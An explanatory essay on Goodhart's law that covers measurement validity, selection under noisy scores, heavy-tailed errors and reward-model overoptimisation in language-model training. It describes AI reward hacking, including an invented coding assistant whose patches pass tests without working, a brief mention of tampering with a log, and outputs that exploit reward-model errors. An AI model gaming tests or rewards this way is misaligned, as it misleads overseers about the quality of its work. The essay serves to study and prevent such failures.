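# How measurement creates gaps between metrics and goals, and how to design metrics and rewards that resist gaming

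## Goals, measures and the steps between them

Schools, hospitals and governments cannot directly measure many of the things they care about, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care, so they rely on proxies such as changes in pupils' test scores or past medical bills. Engineers who train artificial intelligence systems do much the same when they pick a score for the system to increase. A proxy usually tracks the goal fairly well at first, which is why it was chosen, but it often stops doing so once people or programs work to raise it. Economists, psychologists, anthropologists and computer scientists have all described this problem, often calling it Goodhart's law, though they often mean different things by it.

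The goal is the outcome wanted by whoever sets the measure. A proxy, also called a measure or metric, is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. The measurement process is everything between the goal and the number that people act on. The measurer is the person, organisation or program that produces that number. The gap is the difference between how well things score on the proxy and how well they meet the goal, with both expressed on a common scale.

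Take an invented example. A company trains a coding assistant, a program that writes patches (small changes to existing software). The company wants patches that work, and it rewards the assistant when a patch passes a set of automatic tests. Suppose that someone with unlimited time could establish which patches really work. For the first 100, before any training on the score, the results are these:

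| | Pass the tests | Fail the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch works | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Patch is faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The score is 90, but only 80 patches in 100 work, so the gap is 10 points. This understates the error because the test result is wrong for 18 patches, and the 4 working patches that fail offset 4 of the 14 broken patches that pass. After the company trains the assistant on the score, the score rises to 98 and the number of working patches falls to 75, so the gap grows to 23 points. A real company wouldn't know how many patches work. It would have to estimate the number with slower, more expensive checks, which have errors of their own.

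### The steps of a measurement

The goal (working patches) and the metric's name (the pass rate) stayed the same throughout, but a fault at any of six steps could have produced these numbers.

The first step is to choose an indicator, something observable that represents the goal. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses American health programmes that offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs and rank need by the cost of care. A patient with poorer access to doctors runs up smaller bills, and so appears healthier than an equally ill patient with better access. In the coding example, the indicator is passing the tests, which cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The 14 faulty patches may fail on inputs that no test includes. Since training favours whatever passes, patches that handle only the tested inputs become more common.

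The instrument turns the indicator into a reading. For height, the instrument is a ruler, which people may hold at an angle. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. The company's instrument is the test code. The company may have chosen the right behaviour to test but written some tests badly, so that they compare only the first line of a patch's output with the correct answer. A patch could then pass even if the rest of its output was wrong.

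The measurer comes next, and usually has some discretion. On dating websites people report their own height, and Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Toma and colleagues in which both sexes overstated it, men more often and by larger amounts. At the company, an engineer whose project looks better with a high pass rate might rerun a failed patch until it passes. With enough reruns, nearly all faulty patches that fail only occasionally would pass.

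What survives of the reading is the record. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, describes police departments that came under pressure over their "clearance rate", the proportion of crimes solved. Some officers left complaints unrecorded, or held them back until they had solved the crime. The equivalent at the company could be an innocent bug: the logging program writes "pass" whenever it finds no failure message, so a patch that crashes the test run early counts as a success. (An assistant that altered the log itself would be tampering, which is a different problem from a bad log.)

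Aggregation makes one number out of many records. Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. A Human Rights Watch report quoted by Jacobs and Wallach showed how a claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefit. The payments and dates were recorded correctly, and the error came from adding the two payments together. Similarly, if each patch faces 20 tests and the company counts 18 successes as a pass, a patch that fails the two most important tests passes just as a perfect one does.

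The last step is to use the measurement, and even an accurate one can be wrong for the decision at hand. For example, a cook's standing height is a sensible guide to the height of a kitchen counter unless the cook uses a wheelchair. Similarly, the pass rate may work well enough for comparing two assistants that weren't trained on it but badly as a reward, because training changes the patches an assistant writes. The company could add to the problem by reporting the pass rate on the same tests it used in training. Even if those tests were a fair sample of everything a patch should do, the assistant could learn to pass them without doing as well on other tests.

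The right repair depends on which step is at fault. More tests would help with a narrow indicator but wouldn't fix a log that records crashes as passes. The obvious way to find the faulty step is to follow each faulty patch that passed through the tests, the log and the total, though this is rather laborious.

### Validity and reliability

Social scientists have long assessed measurements by their reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same number when the thing measured has not changed, and valid if that number reflects what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists have mostly skipped both criteria and checked instead whether a model predicts new data well. That check doesn't help if the data record the wrong thing. More recently, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applied both criteria to language models that act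 as judges.

The scores given to Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, are a well-known example of poor reliability. A statistical model that estimated teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach think it extremely unlikely that his teaching had changed that much. They add that an unstable measurement is not always a bad one, because the thing being measured may have changed, as when adults get shorter with age.

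A measure can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading of a person's height as the true height plus an error,

reading = true height + error,

and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on the true height. Now suppose that the ruler has lost its first centimetre. Every reading is a centimetre too high, the mean converges on the wrong height, and the readings agree with one another very well. The coding tests can behave like the broken ruler. Run them tomorrow on the same 100 patches and, if nothing in them depends on chance, the score is 90 again, while 80 patches work. Repetition removes the part of the error that varies and leaves the part that stays. (Random error does its own kind of damage once somebody selects on the score.)

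Real data on medical costs show the same thing. Bills are among the most repeatable records, but Jacobs and Wallach report that Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that only 18% of the patients one cost-prediction model selected for extra care were Black.

Since nobody can look at the goal directly, people have to argue for validity from several sides, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree. They distinguish seven aspects:

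- Face validity: the numbers look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole of the thing meant, and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with established measures of the same thing.
- Discriminant validity: it does not follow some other quantity that it ought to be independent of.
- Predictive validity: it predicts related facts that did not go into it.
- Hypothesis validity: it bears out what researchers already have reason to believe about the thing.
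- Consequential validity: the effects of using it are acceptable.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measures can share a flaw. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest as a new crime. It would probably agree with other scores that do the same, but we would learn nothing from that agreement about crimes that led to no arrest or arrests of people who had committed no crime. A second test suite by the people who wrote the first would be a similarly poor check on the coding assistant.

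Sometimes the dispute is over the goal itself. ProPublica's journalists and the maker of COMPAS disagreed about whether the risk score was fair to Black defendants. The journalists pointed out that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company answered that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for either group. Later work showed that no such score can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides had different ideas of fairness, so better measurement could not have settled the dispute. The idea of a gap between metric and goal is limited in the same way, because it applies only once somebody has decided what the goal is.

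Consequential validity differs from the others on the list because it makes the quality of a measure depend partly on how people use it. School districts used teachers' scores to decide who kept their jobs, and some teachers responded by teaching to the test. Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern were all concerned with such effects.

### Three statements that share a name

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to count the money supply, and the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018) that each country tended to choose the count with the most stable relationship to national income up to that date. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the counts that the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney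 that a pattern that has held in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

He calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, and he allows that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway. Selection may be another reason for caution, because a series chosen for its record has probably had some luck and would tend to fall back further than the others even if no central bank had targeted it.

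Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's remark. He claimed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In Chicago, he wrote, people trusted the census more than the voting, even though the voting had elaborate precautions and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He was comparing reputations, and he conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

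The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), and adapted the line from Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure". Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

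Goodhart's statement is about a relationship between two quantities, and it can hold without anyone cheating. Campbell's is about people under pressure, and it comes in degrees. Strathern's is about whether a measure can still be used to distinguish one case from another. The coding example fits all three. Before training, 84% of the patches that passed worked, against 40% of those that failed. Afterwards, 75% of all patches work, and so do between 74% and 77% of those that pass, so a pass is now almost worthless as evidence that a patch works. This is the collapse Goodhart described. The number of working patches also fell from 80 to 75, which is the kind of damage to the work itself that Campbell described. And with only two failures in 100, the score barely separates one patch from another, as Strathern would expect.

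They need not occur together. If training had made 98 patches work and the same 98 passed, the score would still be no better at telling patches apart, but there would be no gap. People often treat these claims as one and add others. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines the law as the observation that measuring something changes behaviour, which is a different claim.

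### Four variants, and an objection

Manheim and Garrabrant note that nobody had laid these terms out formally. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they build on four mechanisms that Garrabrant had listed earlier:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
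- Causal: the person in charge intervenes and thereby breaks the link, as when a mass of new windmills slows the wind that a model had promised them.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different aims, breaks the link.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. It adds that the other classes are statistical while this one depends on who is acting, which makes it hard to show that the four do not overlap. Manheim replied that the paper had already called this class less clear than the rest and in need of more work. The objection seems right, because Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms. The label therefore specifies who is acting but not how. It covers both a student who crams for the exam and an executive who falsifies the accounts, though stopping them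 would take quite different precautions.

The post also objects that regressional error is not what Goodhart meant. Taller people are on average better at basketball, but the tallest person is unlikely to be the best player. Height was always an imperfect guide to skill, and it is no less reliable among the tallest people. This is a fair reading of Goodhart, but someone who picks a team by height will still be disappointed with the players.

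### Surrogation

Gaming is raising the score without serving the goal, while the measurement process stays the same. Someone who games a measure can usually tell the score from the goal. Surrogation is the habit of treating the measure as the goal. For example, a manager whose task is to satisfy customers comes to think that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term "surrogation". They found that managers tended to act as if the measure were the strategy, even when maximising the measure worked against the strategy. Tying pay to the measure made this worse, but the tendency was weaker when pay depended on several measures than when it depended on one. It persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, so greed does not seem to be the whole explanation. They suggest that people replace a hard question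 with an easier one without noticing. In later work by Tayler and other colleagues, showing managers a measure was enough to produce the tendency.

A field study of 27 managers found executives who saw surrogation as useful and designed their dashboards to produce it, so that staff would pursue the strategy by pursuing the numbers. This could work where the numbers measure the strategy well, but the evidence for it is largely the managers' own beliefs about their performance.

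Outsiders can find it hard to tell surrogation from an excuse. Campbell describes a Texarkana scheme that paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test score improved. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific items on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test.

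## Selecting on a measure that contains error

The Texarkana contractors' pay depended on the test scores. But picking the candidate with the highest score can also create a gap, even when nobody has tried to raise a score.

Suppose that the coding assistant drafts 100 patches for the same fault and a rater scores the quality of each. The rater is honest, and her mistakes are as likely to be generous as harsh. Write

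M = G + error,

where M is the score and G is the goal, here the true quality of the patch. Assume that G and the error are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average patch is then worth 0. The company keeps the patch with the highest score and wants to know how good it is.

### The best of 100

Take a patch with score m. The company knows only that two numbers, quality and error, add up to m. They are independent and have the same distribution, so their expected values must be equal, and each is half the total:

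expected G, given M = m, is m/2.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages about 2.51. Each score is the sum of two such draws, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best score therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55, of which about 1.77 is the patch's true worth and the rest is error. The errors still average roughly zero over all 100 patches, but a large positive error probably helped the winning patch get the top score.

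This is the regressional failure of the previous section, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact metric. Expecting the patch to be worth 3.55 would be a mistake, but a patch worth 1.77 is still much better than a random one. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original forum post on the four variants, points out that the top score is still the best choice if nothing else is wrong.

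The gap widens as the company looks at more patches. With 10 candidates the best score averages 2.18 and the winner is worth 1.09; with 10,000 the figures are 5.45 and 2.72. Growth is slow because the best of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log N), a textbook bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse this kind of selection. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

A second rater helps. If the two raters' errors are independent, averaging their scores halves the variance of the error. For normal distributions, the fraction of a score that reflects quality is

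variance of G / (variance of G + variance of error),

which is now 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. The best average score falls to 3.07, but the patch that earns it is worth 2.05.

Averaging can't remove a bias that both raters share. If they add the same constant to every score, the numbers are too high but the ranking stays correct, so the company still picks the same patch, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. A shared bias that varies from patch to patch does more damage. Both raters might be too impressed by long patches, for example. Suppose that such a bias accounts for half the variance of each rater's error:

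| Who scores the 100 patches | Best score | Worth of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Two raters, independent errors | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| Two raters, half the error variance shared | 3.32 | 1.90 | 1.42 |
| Unlimited raters, half the error variance shared | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| Somebody who sees true quality | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |

An unlimited panel with the shared bias does no better than two raters with independent errors.

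The company may also want an accurate estimate of how good its pick is. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests selecting on one proxy and then measuring the winner with another whose error is independent. If one rater picks the winner, a second rater with independent error would score it 1.77 on average, which is correct. A second rater who shares half the error variance with the first would score it 2.66 on average, which is too high.

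### Heavy tails

Selecting the highest score works fairly well when errors are normally distributed, because very large errors are so rare. Suppose the winning patch scores 6. If quality and error are both standard normal, a quality of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 6. Suppose instead that quality is still normal but the probability density of a large error x falls in proportion to 1/x⁴. The average patch with an error of 6 is then between five and six times as likely as the good patch with an error of 3, so a very high score mostly indicates a very large error.

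The tail of a distribution is the part at extreme values, and a distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability there falls more slowly than any exponential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how different tails affect the correlation between goal and score among the top-scoring candidates.

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, this correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected value of the goal keeps rising. The paper calls this a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

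When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises with the selection threshold at first and then stays flat. If an exponential error exceeds some level, it does so by the same amount on average, whatever the level. So among candidates above a high enough threshold, good and bad ones have the same expected score, and a stricter threshold does not favor the good ones.

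A power-law error, with a density that falls like x to the power −β, is worse. The further out the error already is, the further it can be expected to overshoot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a candidate of quality g that passes a high threshold m has an expected score of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

With β = 4 and a threshold of 10, candidates of quality 0 that pass have an average score of 15, while those of quality 1 average 14.5. The worse candidates need larger errors to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further the score exceeds the threshold on average. Quality and score are therefore negatively correlated among the candidates that pass. As the threshold rises further, their expected quality falls back to the average of the whole pool, so selecting on the score no longer helps.

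El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this. If the goal and the measure have a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to select anything narrower than the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from cases where the goal is bounded and the error isn't, so it doesn't apply everywhere. The effect of selection depends on whether the goal or the error more easily produces extreme values. In one of their examples, both have power-law tails but the goal's is thinner, and the harm begins only at about the top one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1.

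It is hard to tell from a limited sample which case applies. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated selection from up to 512 candidates with errors drawn from Student's t distribution, whose tail gets thinner as a parameter called the degrees of freedom rises. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's quality rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. With 30 it only rose, although in theory it must eventually fall there too, at some point beyond 512 candidates.

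### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is a convenient assumption, and probably often a false one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped it. In their normal case, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and for a high threshold m

expected G, given M > m, is roughly m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and no covariance, the fraction is two thirds, as it was with two raters. A covariance of 0.3 lowers it to 0.62, because errors then tend to be large where quality is high and make up more of the score. A covariance of −0.3 raises it to 0.78. Selection keeps improving the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error, even though the correlation among the top candidates goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign".

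They summarise the result as holding for light-tailed goals and errors in general, but the proof covers only jointly normal variables. Such variables can't represent a measure that is more erratic for some candidates than for others, and that difference is enough to do harm. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), quality is standard normal. Candidates with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and everyone else is scored without error. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to middling candidates, because such a score is far more likely to come from a lucky error than from exceptional quality.

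If the measure is most erratic for the worst candidates, the top-scoring candidate can be worse than a random pick. Gui and colleagues proved this for normally distributed errors and reproduced it in simulation. Rank accuracy (how often the proxy puts the better of two candidates first) was as high as 0.83 in one of the simulations where quality began to fall. Rank accuracy mostly reflects ordinary candidates, but with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time.

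A formula in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives an idea of when the turn comes. It applies to problems whose answers are either right or wrong, with normally distributed scores for each group. Suppose that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at roughly

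n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1, that happens at about 7 candidates when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and at about 3,000 when they are 1 and 1.25. Setting a safe number of candidates this way would therefore require precise estimates of both standard deviations, and the formula is only a leading-order approximation.

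Heavy-tailed error that also depends on the goal value is worse still. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the lowest possible goal value is zero and large errors fall mostly on candidates near zero. As the score rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, whereas independent error would only have returned it to the average. Making the error's tail thinner speeds up the fall, but in this construction it also ties large errors more closely to bad candidates, so the result doesn't show that thin tails are generally dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example with no minimum goal value, in which the expected goal falls without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so checking the measure's bias and typical error would not reveal the problem.

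### KL divergence, and a way round it

Training applies optimisation pressure too, as selection from a fixed pool does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model moves too far from the model they started with, because they expect the reward model to be fairly accurate near that starting point.

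The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained model P and an original model Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outputs x of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence of the trained model from the original is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the outputs that the trained model produces. It is zero if the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

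Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces an output with an error above t with probability 1/t³. For t = 100, that is one output in a million. A trained model that produces such outputs once in 100 times gains at least 1 point of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the original. For t = 10,000, the original probability is one in a trillion. Raising it to one in 10,000 also adds at least 1 point, but the divergence is only about 0.0017 nats. Using rarer and more extreme errors can bring the divergence as close to zero as one likes, even for a gain of 1,000 points. None of this reward needs to come from better answers, and on nearly every prompt the trained model behaves just as the original did.

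When rewards are normally distributed, by contrast, raising the average reward by one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of at least half a nat, however the model achieves it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

The proof for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would raise both the reward and the divergence. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The rewards looked roughly normally distributed on sampled text, apart from one ambiguous case with random inputs. A search for high-reward strings found nothing worth exploiting.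 Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the reward by about 0.03. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but they are little evidence about later models or about rewards known to be heavy-tailed, such as trading profits.

### Extremal failure

In the example of the 100 patches, the same rule generated every score. In extremal failure, the old relationship no longer holds, which Manheim and Garrabrant say can happen in two ways. A simplified model may fit the observed cases but be wrong outside them, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the process itself may change, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

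The basketball team picked by height was a case of regressional failure. For extremal failure, *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Data on players of ordinary heights would not have revealed this problem.

The post also gives a mathematical example in which goal and proxy are positively correlated normal variables, but only points within a circle around the origin are possible. Among a moderate number of candidates, the one with the highest proxy tends to have a high goal value too, because of the correlation. With enough candidates, the boundary determines the winner, which lies at the point on the circle where the proxy is highest and the goal value is zero.

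It can be hard to tell from results alone which failure has occurred. Independent normal error never makes the expected goal fall as the score rises, so a fall rules out that model. But heavy-tailed error, or error that depends on the goal, can produce a fall without any change in the rule.

### The overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how hard one can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken many expensive judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in and treated its scores as the gold measure. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and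 gold scores.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, exactly as with the 100 patches. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For best-of-n there is a formula for the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 3.6 nats for 100 answers and about 10 for 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed

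best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it is lost. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the chosen answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held up well. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

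One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, and the gold score on this one had recovered to 0.55 by 30,000 answers. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts.

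Larger proxies did better. With the amount of data fixed, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed, while β shrank as the proxy grew. More data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

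A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get a similar result, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early.

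Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to regressional failure, which they associate with α, and most of the decline to extremal failure, which they associate with β. They reason that independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because the gold score would have kept rising under such noise. Kwa and colleagues suggest dependence between error and goal as the cause, because the reward models they tested had light tails. The two explanations overlap considerably. If a proxy has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, very long answers fall outside the range it learned from, and its errors on them are systematically tied to bad answers. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it also leaves out any difference between the gold model's judgments and what people want.

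### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. These methods use no separate reward model, so the problem evidently doesn't depend on having one. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, so a model again stood in for human judges.

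The effect of data is clearer now. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log C and K),

where C is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. The limit from data follows from the same arithmetic as the best of 100. C comparisons involve at most 2C answers, so even perfect use of them can't beat finding the best of those 2C, and for normal draws that is at most √(2 log 2C) standard deviations above average. It follows that developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of C. Less than that wastes the data, and more risks overoptimisation. Returns diminish severely: taken as a strict proportion, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

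They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels and best-of-n, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The square root also fitted the larger proxies better when labels were noise-free, but with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The experiment is good evidence that returns are close to logarithmic, but much weaker evidence for the square root.

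Other work has revised the idea that decline is the normal outcome. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified four possible patterns when selecting from a pool: steady improvement, improvement then decline, immediate decline, and decline then improvement. Knowing that a proxy is imperfect isn't enough to tell which pattern will occur.

In practice, the rise and fall may be uncommon at the scale of selection people usually use. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, using answers whose correctness could be checked, and found few declines, all in code generation. They also ran a controlled test on mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each. When the reward models were given both question and answer, correctness never clearly declined. When one reward model was given only the answers, correctness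 peaked at the best of 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at the best of 256. There was no clear decline when they masked the question but kept the usual format, which suggests that the unfamiliar format did more harm than the missing information.

However, the 65 combinations had only 32 answers per prompt, compared with up to 60,000 in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Gui and colleagues prove that results from a pool of any size cannot establish with certainty what would happen with a larger one, so they advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

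## Qualities the measure leaves out

The gaps described so far come from errors in the score. A score can also be accurate about what it covers but omit other things that matter. People or programs that work to raise the score may then neglect those things.

Suppose the software company also employs a programmer, and wants her patches to be both correct and easy for colleagues to maintain. It has a flawless test of correctness but no measure of maintainability, and it pays her a bonus for correctness. The argument that this will drain effort from maintainability has five premises:

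1. The goal depends on several qualities.
2. The measure covers only some of them.
3. The agent (here the programmer) puts more effort into a quality if the measure rewards it.
4. The agent's total effort is limited.
5. Effort on one quality does nothing for the others.

If these premises hold and each quality has diminishing returns, the omitted qualities get less effort than the principal (here the company) would choose. The first four hold for most jobs, but the fifth is more doubtful because careful work often improves several qualities at once.

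### One bonus and two qualities

Give the programmer one unit of effort a day, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort she puts into it. If the company values both qualities equally, a day's work is worth

√(effort on correctness) + √(effort on maintainability).

The best split is half and half, which is worth 1.41. With the bonus, she acts as if correctness had a weight of 1 and maintainability a weight of 0.2, where the 0.2 might represent professional pride. Because returns follow a square root, she divides her effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 1 to 0.04, so about 96% goes to correctness and 4% to maintainability. Correctness, which the company measures, rises 39%, from 0.71 to 0.98, but maintainability falls from 0.71 to 0.20, so the total value of the day falls 17%, to 1.18.

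Economists call this problem multitasking, and *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model. One of its aims was to explain why some employers pay fixed wages even though good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. The programmer example suggests how this can make sense. On a fixed wage, she would care equally about both qualities, out of pride, and split her effort evenly. The company would be better off without the bonus unless removing it reduced her total effort by more than about 31%.

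Prendergast (1999) predicts from this work that employers will avoid performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift their effort. But finding few bonuses in such jobs would be rather weak evidence for the theory, because complex work is also harder to measure.

Economists' older explanation for weak incentives is risk. If pay depends partly on luck, a cautious worker will want compensation for the uncertainty. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a measure that differs from the principal's objective generally fails to give ideal incentives even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Measuring more precisely therefore can't solve the problem, and the programmer's test had no error to begin with. If she doesn't mind risk, the company would do better to pay her on a noisy rating that on average reflected both qualities equally, because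 she would then go back to an even split.

### Testing the premises

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. Reward hacking is a learning system's pursuit of high reward in ways that fail the goal, and they argue that it is inevitable under any realistic evaluation. In their model an agent acts as if each quality had an effective weight:

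measured quality: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w
unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is the quality's true weight, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent's behaviour follows the reward instead of the goal. With w = 1, r = 1 and λ = 0.8, the effective weights are 1 and 0.2, the same as the programmer's.

Their main result is that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than in the ideal allocation, and get strictly less if both the ideal and the actual allocation give every quality some effort. The proof, which is sound, compares the ratio of effective weight to true weight across qualities. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one, so effort moves from the unmeasured qualities to the measured ones. The conclusion that the principal always loses also requires that both allocations give every quality some effort, because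 the ideal allocation might ignore the unmeasured qualities anyway.

Wang and Huang intend their axioms to be ones that no alignment researcher could deny. The axioms for this result correspond roughly to the first four premises above. The fifth premise is a separate assumption, made through a production function in which each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, and it is much easier to deny. For example, a programmer who thinks a fault through before she fixes it will probably write a patch that is both more correct and easier to follow.

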